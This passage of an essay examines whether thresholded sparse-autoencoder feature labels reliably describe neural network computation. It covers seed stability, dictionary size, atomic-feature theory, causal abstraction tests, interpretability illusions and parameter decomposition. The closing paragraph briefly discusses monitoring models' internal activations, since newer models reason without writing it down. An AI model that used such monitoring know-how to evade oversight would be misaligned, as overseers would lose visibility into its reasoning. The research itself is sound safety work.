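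In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. About 52% of an SAE's features were stable, meaning they recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. As a group, though, the unstable features occupied much the same part of activation space with every seed. This suggests that much seed dependence is in the individual features rather than in the space they cover together.

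Gerasimov and colleagues used artificial data to show that such crowding is enough to cause instability. They generated the data from 100 known features in a space of 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The other 80 recurred with nearly every seed, but the 20 in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time, since many different sets of directions can describe a plane. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that unstable features in real models may have other causes too.

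The unstable features in GPT-2 were active less often than the stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%, and more of them responded to punctuation or word fragments. Deleting them did little damage to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features as stable ones. The instability is therefore less worrying for someone who wants an overall description of GPT-2 than for someone looking for one rare feature.

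Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE matters more. Fewer than 1% of features were unstable in ReLU SAEs, though these reconstructed the activations less well than Top-K SAEs at similar sparsity.

### Dictionary size

A larger dictionary often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger SAE, this feature split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

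Larger dictionaries also contain new features, not just fragments of features in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs for GPT-2 with 768 and 1,536 features. Of the larger SAE's features, 657 had low similarity to every feature in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, so it had been missing information. Adding features that resembled existing ones usually made the reconstructions worse, because they then included the same information twice.

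Some of the extra features may be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with shapes that are red, green or blue and are circles, squares or triangles. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination. A blue square then activates one feature instead of two, and because training penalises active features, it favours the nine combined features.

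In this example each dictionary's labels supervene on the other's. "Blue" is on exactly when one of the three features for blue shapes is on, and "blue square" is on exactly when both "blue" and "square" are. The larger dictionary has three more features but no more information. But no single feature in the larger dictionary means "blue".

To test whether real features are combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, with only 2,304 features, on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. It broke down a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Such breakdowns are approximate and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Leask and colleagues conclude that no size is likely to give a dictionary that is unique, complete and indivisible, and that researchers should try several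 sizes and choose the one that suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs.

Zhang and Wang see the size of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a choice of how finely to divide up meanings. An SAE with fewer features than concepts has to leave out or merge some concepts, while in one with more, some features must stay unused or duplicate others. Someone first has to decide what counts as one concept, such as whether racket sports are one concept or several.

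### Training data

The amount of training data affects individual features much more than it affects reconstruction. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with SAEs trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that had a match under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

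| Training tokens | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28% | 2% |
| 25 million | 41% | 17% |
| 50 million | 47% | 29% |

The reconstructions were about as good after training on 25 million tokens as after 500 million. A researcher who checked only the reconstructions would conclude that training had gone on long enough, even though most of the features would still change with more data.

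The choice of data also matters. When Ghosh and colleagues picked activations far apart from one another instead of at random, explanation scores were higher in 79% of comparisons, but the reconstructions were worse. This method favours unusually large activations, so the SAE gets an unrepresentative sample.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on a sample and on the full data converge as the data grow, if four conditions hold. The two runs must have the same objective, both sets of data must represent the same population, each run must come close to the best dictionary for its data, and there must be only one best dictionary. Meeting the first three conditions mostly takes care and computing power, but whether there is only one best dictionary depends on the network.

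### The case for atomic features

In the paper whose F1 search came up earlier, Peng and colleagues argue that networks do have a single best dictionary. They start from a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,a_i$$

Here f(x) is the network's representation of the input x, each a_i is a direction, and z_i(x) says how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Peng and colleagues call these M features atoms. They make three assumptions:

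- **Sparsity.** At most K atoms are active on any input, none of them negatively, and their sum equals f(x) exactly.
- **No near-cancellation.** Combining up to 2K directions never gives almost nothing. In symbols, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for some fixed γ > 0 and every list of strengths v with at most 2K non-zero entries, where A is the matrix of all the directions. If two different sets of K atoms gave the same point, their difference would cancel completely, so under this assumption the point fixes which atoms are active.
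- **Richness.** Every set of K atoms occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely enough that no finite number of lines, planes or other smaller subspaces contains them all.

Suppose a rival dictionary also describes every input exactly and has no near-cancellation. Peng and colleagues prove that it must consist of the same atoms, perhaps in a different order, if it never needs as many as K features at once or if it has the same M and K. If it has fewer than M features, it must need at least 2K at once for some input. For example, if the original dictionary has 100,000 atoms and at most 32 are active on any input, such a rival with even one feature fewer would need at least 64 for some input.

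The theorem doesn't apply to the coloured shapes because they violate richness, since no shape is both blue and red. Strictly speaking, real networks violate richness too, because a model with a maximum input length has only finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines. The theorem therefore describes an idealised network, and how well it applies to real ones is an empirical question.

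Real dictionaries are also too small and only approximate. For these, Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle: as a dictionary grows, it recovers more and more of the atoms, starting with the most common. Let p_i be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and T(m) the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary of size m recovers atom i whenever

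$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for a constant C that does not depend on m. The proof requires a nearly optimal dictionary with the right K, and no atom may occur only in the company of another. The guarantee is weak. If the atoms' shares fall off as 1/i², the number of guaranteed atoms grows as √m, so a dictionary four times as large guarantees only twice as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more.

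Another theorem covers hierarchies, in which a narrow feature such as "jazz" is active only when a broad one such as "music" is. It implies that if a broad feature splits as the dictionary grows, it should return once the dictionary is large enough.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, models that turn a whole text into a single point. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts.

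In the SAEs of size 4,096, 73% of the features for Gemini and 69% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs, where a match meant a similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. When the researchers compared activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66%.

SAEs trained on different data, such as texts with and without material from Wikipedia, shared between 26% and 59% of their features. Peng and colleagues compared this with principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. Its directions matched in at most 15% of cases, with a median of 1%. This is a weak baseline, though, because a small change in the data can rotate two such directions if their variances are almost equal.

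The researchers also found that a feature can split at one SAE size but not at a larger one. In Gemini's smallest SAE, the best feature for words beginning with "a" was on for 96% of the words beginning with "ab". At size 2,048 the figure was 24%, because a separate feature was on for most of those words instead, and at size 131,072 it was 95%. The dip disappeared when the researchers let more features be active at once in the smaller SAEs. Some feature splitting may therefore come from too tight a sparsity limit, which the analyst also chooses.

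The threshold of 0.7 is also a choice. Peng and colleagues repeated the comparison across sizes with thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Raising the threshold can only remove possible pairs, so it never increases the number of matches, but how much the number falls depends on the comparison. Between the largest Gemini and Nemotron SAEs, about 27,000 features had matching activations at 0.5 and about 11,000 at 0.7, or 21% and 8% of the total. Excluding features with more than one possible partner made little difference to the overlap across training data, which was 25–57% under this stricter rule.

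A match doesn't guarantee identical labels either. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. A point 2.5 units from the origin along one of them projects to only 1.75 units along the other, so with a threshold of 2 the first feature is on and the second is off.

### How far do the two sides disagree?

Peng and colleagues also retrained some of the Gemini SAEs with a different seed. Their results leave less disagreement between the two sides than the papers' titles suggest.

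| Features in the SAE | With a match under another seed | With a match in every larger SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 (92%) | 303 (59%) |
| 4,096 | 3,564 (87%) | 2,974 (73%) |
| 32,768 | 17,856 (54%) | 15,881 (48%) |

As the SAEs grow, more features have a match under another seed, as the recovery principle predicts, but their share falls, as Paulo and Belrose found. The largest SAE in the table has the lowest share, even though it has the easiest test in the last column because only two SAEs are larger.

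Both sides also agree that common features are more likely to recur. In the larger SAEs of Peng and colleagues, these features were much more likely to persist, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable features were active more often.

The disagreement is about the features without a match. On the atomic theory, each is a mixture that a larger dictionary would separate into atoms. Peng and colleagues give the example of a Gemini feature that responds to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, which have separate features in the largest SAE. On the other view, some features would keep varying between seeds, however large the dictionary. If the atomic theory is right, a dictionary with room for every atom should come out the same under every seed, so the falling share of matched features in the table should eventually rise towards 100%, but nobody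 has yet shown that it does.

There is also a reason to doubt that it will rise all the way. Any three directions in a plane can cancel each other, so the 20 crowded features in the artificial data of Gerasimov and colleagues violate the assumption of no near-cancellation. Where a real network packs many features into a few dimensions, the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply. Peng and colleagues reply that such structure can be an illusion, because features that are active together can trace out a curve even if their directions are unrelated. That may be true of the dates and colours they examined, but it doesn't explain why the directions of the unstable features in GPT-2 filled fewer dimensions than those of the stable ones.

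Peng and colleagues studied the outputs of embedding models, while the seed studies by Paulo and Belrose and by Gerasimov and colleagues looked inside language models. I expect the atomic theory to hold for a core of common features in both, but the size of that core inside a language model is still unknown.

### Which choices are arbitrary?

Changing the seed for an unstable feature is much like moving the boundary from 301 K to 300.998 K in Ehmann's example. The label changes even though the network doesn't, and there is no reason to prefer one seed over another. The choice of seed is just as arbitrary for a stable feature, but it hardly affects the result.

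Dictionary size is more like the width of the macro regions, since different purposes justify different sizes. If a physicist cuts every macro region in half, the new regions still determine the old ones. But a larger SAE doesn't simply subdivide the features of a smaller one. In Gemini's SAE of size 4,096, 27% of the features had no match in at least one larger SAE. Some of these may still be represented as combinations of features, as "blue" is among the coloured shapes, but others may be missing.

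The choice of training data isn't arbitrary in the same way, because it determines which features are common enough for the SAE to learn. A researcher who wants to study medical conversations has good reason to train on medical text. One could compare the resulting SAE to Hemmo and Shenker's measuring instruments, whose divisions are relative but objective.

The random draw of examples for an explanation has no such justification. It adds measurement noise, which researchers can reduce by averaging over several draws.

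Recurrence across seeds is good evidence of structure, but it doesn't rule out artefacts that training produces with every seed. If training favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", the combination will recur even if the network represents colour and shape separately. Changing the size or the sparsity limit is a better test for that kind of artefact.

Gerasimov and colleagues ruled out the possibility that SAEs find recurring features regardless of what they are trained on. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. Explanations of features from this random network could still score well, so a good explanation score is weaker evidence than recurrence that a feature reflects something the network has learned.

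They also used recurrence to build a better dictionary. They pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary one, and far fewer of its features depended on the seed. The analyst still has to choose the dictionary's size and how similar two features must be to count as the same.

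## When does a thresholded label describe what the network computes?

Supervenience alone doesn't make a label useful. Suppose a researcher calls a feature on when the third decimal place of its activation is odd, so that 2.113 is on and 2.114 is off. Given this rule, the weights and input determine the label, just as they would with a threshold of 2. But the rest of the network almost certainly responds to 2.113 and 2.114 in nearly the same way, and it may respond very differently to 2.113 and 9.113, which share a label.

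A thresholded label describes what the network computes only if the activations it groups together have the same effect on later computation. Defenders of Boltzmannian macro regions apply a similar standard when they justify a partition by the large-scale regularities it reveals. In a network, researchers can test this directly by changing any activation and measuring the effect.

### Intervening and mapping

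Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, describe a general test of whether a simple algorithm is a faithful description of a network. It needs two maps. One, π, translates a complete state of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. The other, ω, translates interventions on the network, such as setting a neuron to 5, into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an exact abstraction of the network L if

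$$\pi\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention i that has a counterpart in the algorithm. On the left, we intervene on the network, let it run and map the result. On the right, we map the intervention first and then carry it out on the algorithm. Both routes have to end in the same place.

Researchers mostly use interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the source, and record part of its activations. Then they run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding activations with the recorded ones.

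Suppose a feature is labelled "on" when its activation is above 2, and an algorithm's only internal variable is this label. One text gives an activation of 2.1 and another gives 9, so both are labelled "on", and swapping one label for the other doesn't change the algorithm's output. The algorithm therefore describes what the network computes only if replacing 2.1 with 9 also leaves the network's output unchanged. Whether it does depends on the unit that receives the feature.

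| Output of the later unit | At a = 2.1 | At a = 9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 when the feature is on, 0 when it is off | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3a | 6.3 | 27 | 20.7 |

The label supervenes on the weights and the input in both networks, but it is sufficient only in the first, where the feature affects the output only through the label. In the second, no rule based on the label alone can give both 6.3 and 27.

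The label arguably describes the first network better than the activation does. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would have pecked at a scarlet one too. It would be similarly misleading to say that the first unit output 3 because the activation was 2.1.

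### Cut-offs further on in the network

Suppose the second unit's output, 3a, matters only because the network answers "yes" when this output exceeds 5. The answer is "yes" exactly when a is above 5/3, so a label with a threshold of 5/3 determines the answer but not the unit's output. The researcher's threshold of 2 is slightly too high. When a is 1.8, the label is off, but the unit's output is 5.4 and the answer is "yes".

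Here the network does have a threshold, and the researcher can find it by experiment. But a feature usually affects many later units. If one responds when a is above 5/3 and another when a is above 4, a single yes-or-no label can't be sufficient for both. We need three groups of activations, and each additional cut-off adds another group, until it's simpler to keep the activation itself.

A label can also be nearly sufficient. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Suppose four texts have activations of 0, 1.8, 2.1 and 9, and nothing else affects the answer. There are 16 possible pairs of base and source, including those that use the same text twice. With a threshold of 2, the label gives the wrong answer in the four pairs whose source is the text at 1.8, so the accuracy is 75%. If the researcher leaves that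 text out, the accuracy is 100%. The test therefore depends on reference data, much as a quantile threshold does. It may also have its own threshold, because Geiger and colleagues count an algorithm as an approximate abstraction when its score passes a cut-off that the researcher chooses.

One of their own examples shows how easily a thresholded label can seem sufficient. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers by computing

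$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1) + x_1 + x_2\big)$$

For 3 and 1, this gives (2 + 0 + 4)/2 = 3. Geiger and colleagues reduce the two ReLU activations to a label for whether the first number is larger. The algorithm then outputs the first number if the label is on and the second if it is off, which is correct for every pair of numbers.

They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but it fails their test. For 6 and 1, the ReLU activations are 5 and 0. If we put these into the run on 3 and 1, the network outputs (5 + 0 + 4)/2 = 4.5. The label is on for both pairs, so the same swap in the algorithm leaves the output at 3. The network uses the size of the difference as well as its sign. This doesn't show on ordinary inputs because the size always matches the input numbers.

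Coarse values can also lack laws of their own. Geiger and colleagues give the example of adding numbers after rounding them down to a multiple of ten. 18 and 17 both become 10, so their rounded values sum to 20, but the true sum is 35, which rounds down to 30. For 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, the sum of the rounded numbers is 10 too small, so the average error over all pairs is 4.5. The rounded sum supervenes on the original numbers but not on the rounded ones. Similarly, the labels in one layer of a network may not determine the labels in the next, even though the activations in the first layer do.

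The range of inputs matters as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task in which a person or an animal sees two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. A small network can do this by computing the difference within each pair, p and q, and then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99\,(p + q)\big)$$

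with "yes" for an output of zero. If the objects are all zeros and ones, then p and q are also 0 or 1. A label that says whether p is above zero loses nothing, and any threshold from 0 up to just below 1 would do equally well. But suppose the objects can be any numbers, and the differences are 0.001 and 1. Neither pair matches, so the answer should be "yes", but the output is about 0.008 and the network answers "no". This happens whenever one difference is above zero but less than 1/199 of the other. With the same weights, the labels are sufficient for one set of inputs and insufficient for another.

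### Maps that fit anything

Nobody designs a trained network so that one neuron stands for "the first pair matches". Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers who trained a network on the matching task couldn't align the expected algorithm with sets of individual neurons. The researchers succeeded after rotating the space of activations, which replaces the neurons with new perpendicular directions. So whether the network implements the algorithm depends on which translations between activations and the algorithm's variables we allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation relative to that choice.

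Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if we allow every translation that can be reversed. They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under five assumptions:

- It is possible to number the inputs, as it is with texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Each layer has activations that lead to every possible output.
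- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The abstraction is of the kind researchers usually test for, in which swapped-in values all come from runs on real inputs.

The argument depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input produces its own pattern of activations, the map can identify the input from the pattern. It is then in effect a huge lookup table, which can give the values that any algorithm's variables would take on that input. After a swap, the map can select a pattern that leads the network to the algorithm's answer, because the third assumption guarantees that such a pattern exists.

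Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, comparing single neurons, rotations, and non-linear maps that were themselves neural networks. On the matching task, rotations fit the expected algorithm well in the first two layers and much worse in the third, which would suggest that the relevant variables are in the earlier layers. With non-linear maps, however, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network.

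A second experiment used Pythia language models and sentences such as "Ann and Ben went to the market, and Ben gave a pear to", where the next word should be "Ann". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on models with random weights. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest models, which cannot do the task even when fully trained. The alignment with these two models was worse after training than before.

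These models fall outside the theorem, since they don't solve the task. The most likely explanation is that the map learned the task itself and used the model as a source of distinct patterns. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. They conclude that such a map counts as an interpretation only if it works on new inputs. But the original maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so holding back some sentences at random isn't enough. The new inputs have to differ in a way that a memorised table couldn't handle.

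The result has further limits. One of the algorithms for the matching task copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. No map aligned it with the network much better than chance, although the theorem implies that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained. In the largest Pythia model they tested, rotations came close to perfect accuracy only once the model had learned the task. This suggests that rotations are more sensitive to what a model has learned, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't turn this intuition into an argument.

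Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the problem with an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational ones is allowed. The three propose judging mappings by how well they support generalisation and prediction. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. If there is reason to think that a network represents something linearly, a researcher can allow only linear mappings. Otherwise, the researcher has to trade accuracy against complexity.

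An SAE label is a very simple map by this standard, because it uses one direction and one threshold. If it passes an interchange test, the result is hard to dismiss as the work of a lookup table. But searching a large dictionary for the best label brings back some of the flexibility. If a dictionary had 100,000 features, each on for a random half of all texts, about 98 of them would match any ten particular yes-or-no answers by luck, since each has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Real features are on far less often and are not independent, but the remedy is still to choose the feature and threshold on one set of texts and run the swaps on another.

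### Simple maps that mislead

Even a linear map can pass the test when the network doesn't have the variable being tested for. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps do this by connecting causally unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

A network with two numbers, c and e, shows how this can happen. Let c be 1 for texts about tennis and 0 for all others, but suppose no later part of the network uses it. Let e be 0 on every real text, but suppose that the output would rise by 10e if it were anything else. A researcher who looks along the diagonal between the two measures

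$$a = \frac{c + e}{\sqrt{2}}$$

which is about 0.71 for texts about tennis and 0 for the rest. With a threshold of 0.5, the label is right every time.

Suppose we take the activation along the diagonal from a tennis text and put it into the run on a soup recipe. Both c and e become 0.5, and the output rises by 5. The feature seems to represent tennis and to affect the output, but on real texts tennis has no effect on the output. Setting c alone to 1 in the recipe run exposes the mistake, because the output doesn't change.

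Sutter and colleagues cite earlier work that calls such cases "interpretability illusions", as well as a reply that disputes some of the criticism. Rotations sometimes fail to find meaningful variables where more flexible maps succeed, so *Parasite Features* recommends using flexible maps where simple ones fail and then checking whether the apparent causal pathway is real.

### Several explanations of one network

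A label may also pass every test and still be one of several good descriptions. Take a network that receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. It computes

$$p = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad q = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

and answers "yes" when p − 2q is above 0.5. One researcher thresholds both neurons at zero. On this reading, p stands for "at least one input is 1", q stands for "both are", and the network answers "yes" when p is on and q is off. Another researcher says that p counts the inputs that are 1, and that the network answers "yes" when the count is more than twice q.

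The label and count descriptions of p both give the correct answer after every possible swap. Replacing a p of 1 with a p of 2 never changes the answer, so we can't determine which description is right from experiments that measure only the answer. The count description is better if we measure p − 2q, because when q is 0, the total is 1 for a p of 1 and 2 for a p of 2.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looks for this kind of ambiguity systematically. It uses Boolean functions like the one above, and networks small enough for the researchers to list all the candidate explanations. The paper tries both of the usual strategies, and neither gives a unique answer. The first strategy is to find the part of the network responsible for a behaviour and then interpret it, but several subsets of the network can reproduce the behaviour, and one subset can have several interpretations. The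 second is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, but several algorithms can align with the same network, and one algorithm can align with it in several places.

Some explanations of the same network are compatible. For example, "at least one input is 1" is a coarser version of "the number of inputs that are 1", so both can be true of the same neuron. Other explanations are rivals because they involve different intermediate steps. The paper raises the possibility that an explanation doesn't need to be unique, as long as it lets us predict and control the network. If understanding does require a unique explanation, researchers will need stricter criteria than they now use. We also can't infer from results on tiny networks how common rival explanations are in large ones, where nobody can list all the candidates.

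The location of a variable in the network can be just as unclear. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under corresponding interventions need not show which part of the network represents which variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that more than one map can align the same network with the same algorithm.

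Geiger, Harding and Icard compare two circuits for the matching task. The first works out whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and then compares the results. The second has a part D₁ that computes whether the first pair matches and a part D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No single part of the second circuit computes whether the second pair matches. But the second pair matches exactly when D₁ and D₂ agree, so a reversible translation turns the second circuit into the first. To change the result for the first pair without changing the result for the second, we'd have to override D₁ and also rewrite how D₂ works. Geiger, Harding and Icard ask whether we should say that the second circuit implements the first circuit's three-step algorithm.

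Passing a swap test supports the claim that the network distinguishes the cases a thresholded feature separates and uses the distinction. It gives much weaker support to the claim that this direction is the only place where the network makes the distinction.

### Starting from the weights

All these tests begin with activations, and so with a choice of which activations to look at and in which directions. Parameter decomposition begins with the weights instead. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as a way to split a network's weights into parts that each carry out one piece of its computation:

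$$w = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

The parts should add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input.

In a later version by Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey, a small extra network gives each part an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. Training tests these numbers by weakening the parts at random. If a part has an importance of 0.3 on some input, multiplying it by any number from 0.3 to 1 should leave the output nearly unchanged. If its importance is 0, even removing it should have little effect on the output. The method therefore includes an intervention test. Because that test is based on the network's output, rescaling a neuron and its part of the weights doesn't change the importances.

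This removes the choice of a dictionary for each layer's activations. It also prevents the method from leaving much out, since the parts have to add up to the weights, whereas the features of an SAE may miss a good deal of the activations. But the weights alone don't determine the parts. Suppose one layer just copies two numbers, x and y. We can split it into a part that copies x and a part that copies y. We can also split it into these two:

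$$(x, y) \to \left(\tfrac{x+y}{2}, \tfrac{x+y}{2}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (x, y) \to \left(\tfrac{x-y}{2}, \tfrac{y-x}{2}\right)$$

In both splits, the two parts add up to the same layer. If the inputs are (4, 0) and (0, 4), the first split needs only one part for each input, while the second needs both. If the inputs are (4, 4) and (4, −4), the second split needs only one part for each input, while the first needs both. Which split the method selects depends on the training inputs, so they belong in the supervenience base, along with the number of parts and the strength of the penalty for using them.

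The importances are graded, so listing the parts a network uses on an input requires a cut-off. A part with an importance of 0.3 is on the list if the cut-off is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5. Someone still has to choose the threshold, although it now applies to how much the output depends on a part, which is closer to what we want to know than how strongly a feature responds.

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, use weights in a different way. They object that automated explanations of features depend heavily on the language model that writes them and on the quality of the dataset, and often miss how features interact. They start from transcoders, in which one feature's effect on a later one splits into a part that varies with the input and a part that doesn't. If feature i has activation a_i and writes along the direction d_i, and feature j reads along e_j, then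 feature i contributes

$$a_i \,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the score of feature j. If the product in brackets is 0.5, the contribution is 1.05 when a_i is 2.1 and 4.5 when it is 9, but the 0.5 is the same for every text. Their tool WeightLens uses such fixed connections to describe features, and a companion, CircuitLens, examines how interactions between components produce a feature's activations.

A description based on fixed connections doesn't depend on which texts a researcher sampled, and the choice of texts was a large source of variation in explanation scores. The transcoder is still trained on data, with its own seed, size and sparsity setting, and it still has a threshold that decides when each feature is active. Since nearly all connections between features are nonzero, a short description also needs another cut-off to leave out the weak ones.

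The most direct way to avoid the dictionary is to use the network's own neurons. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers gave up on neurons too early. He attributes the confusing neurons of InceptionV1, an early image network, to flaws in its architecture and to weak tools, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret with ordinary architectural improvements. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could label features without training a second network, and differences between SAE seeds would no longer matter. They would still have to choose thresholds, and any fixed threshold above zero would again depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron.

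*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that when Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This supports treating weak activations as off, but not treating the remaining 8% as equally on, because the experiment left their strengths unchanged. To test a yes-or-no label, the researchers would also have to replace each remaining activation with a single "on" value for its neuron and measure the loss again. Testingthewaters adds that one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models behave in unfamiliar situations, which average loss on familiar text may not reflect.

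Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) wrote in December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes monitoring their internal activations more urgent. A label in a monitor has to meet a lower standard than a label in an explanation, because it only has to predict the model's behavior on the inputs being monitored. It can do that even if replacing an activation of 2.1 with 9 would change the output.
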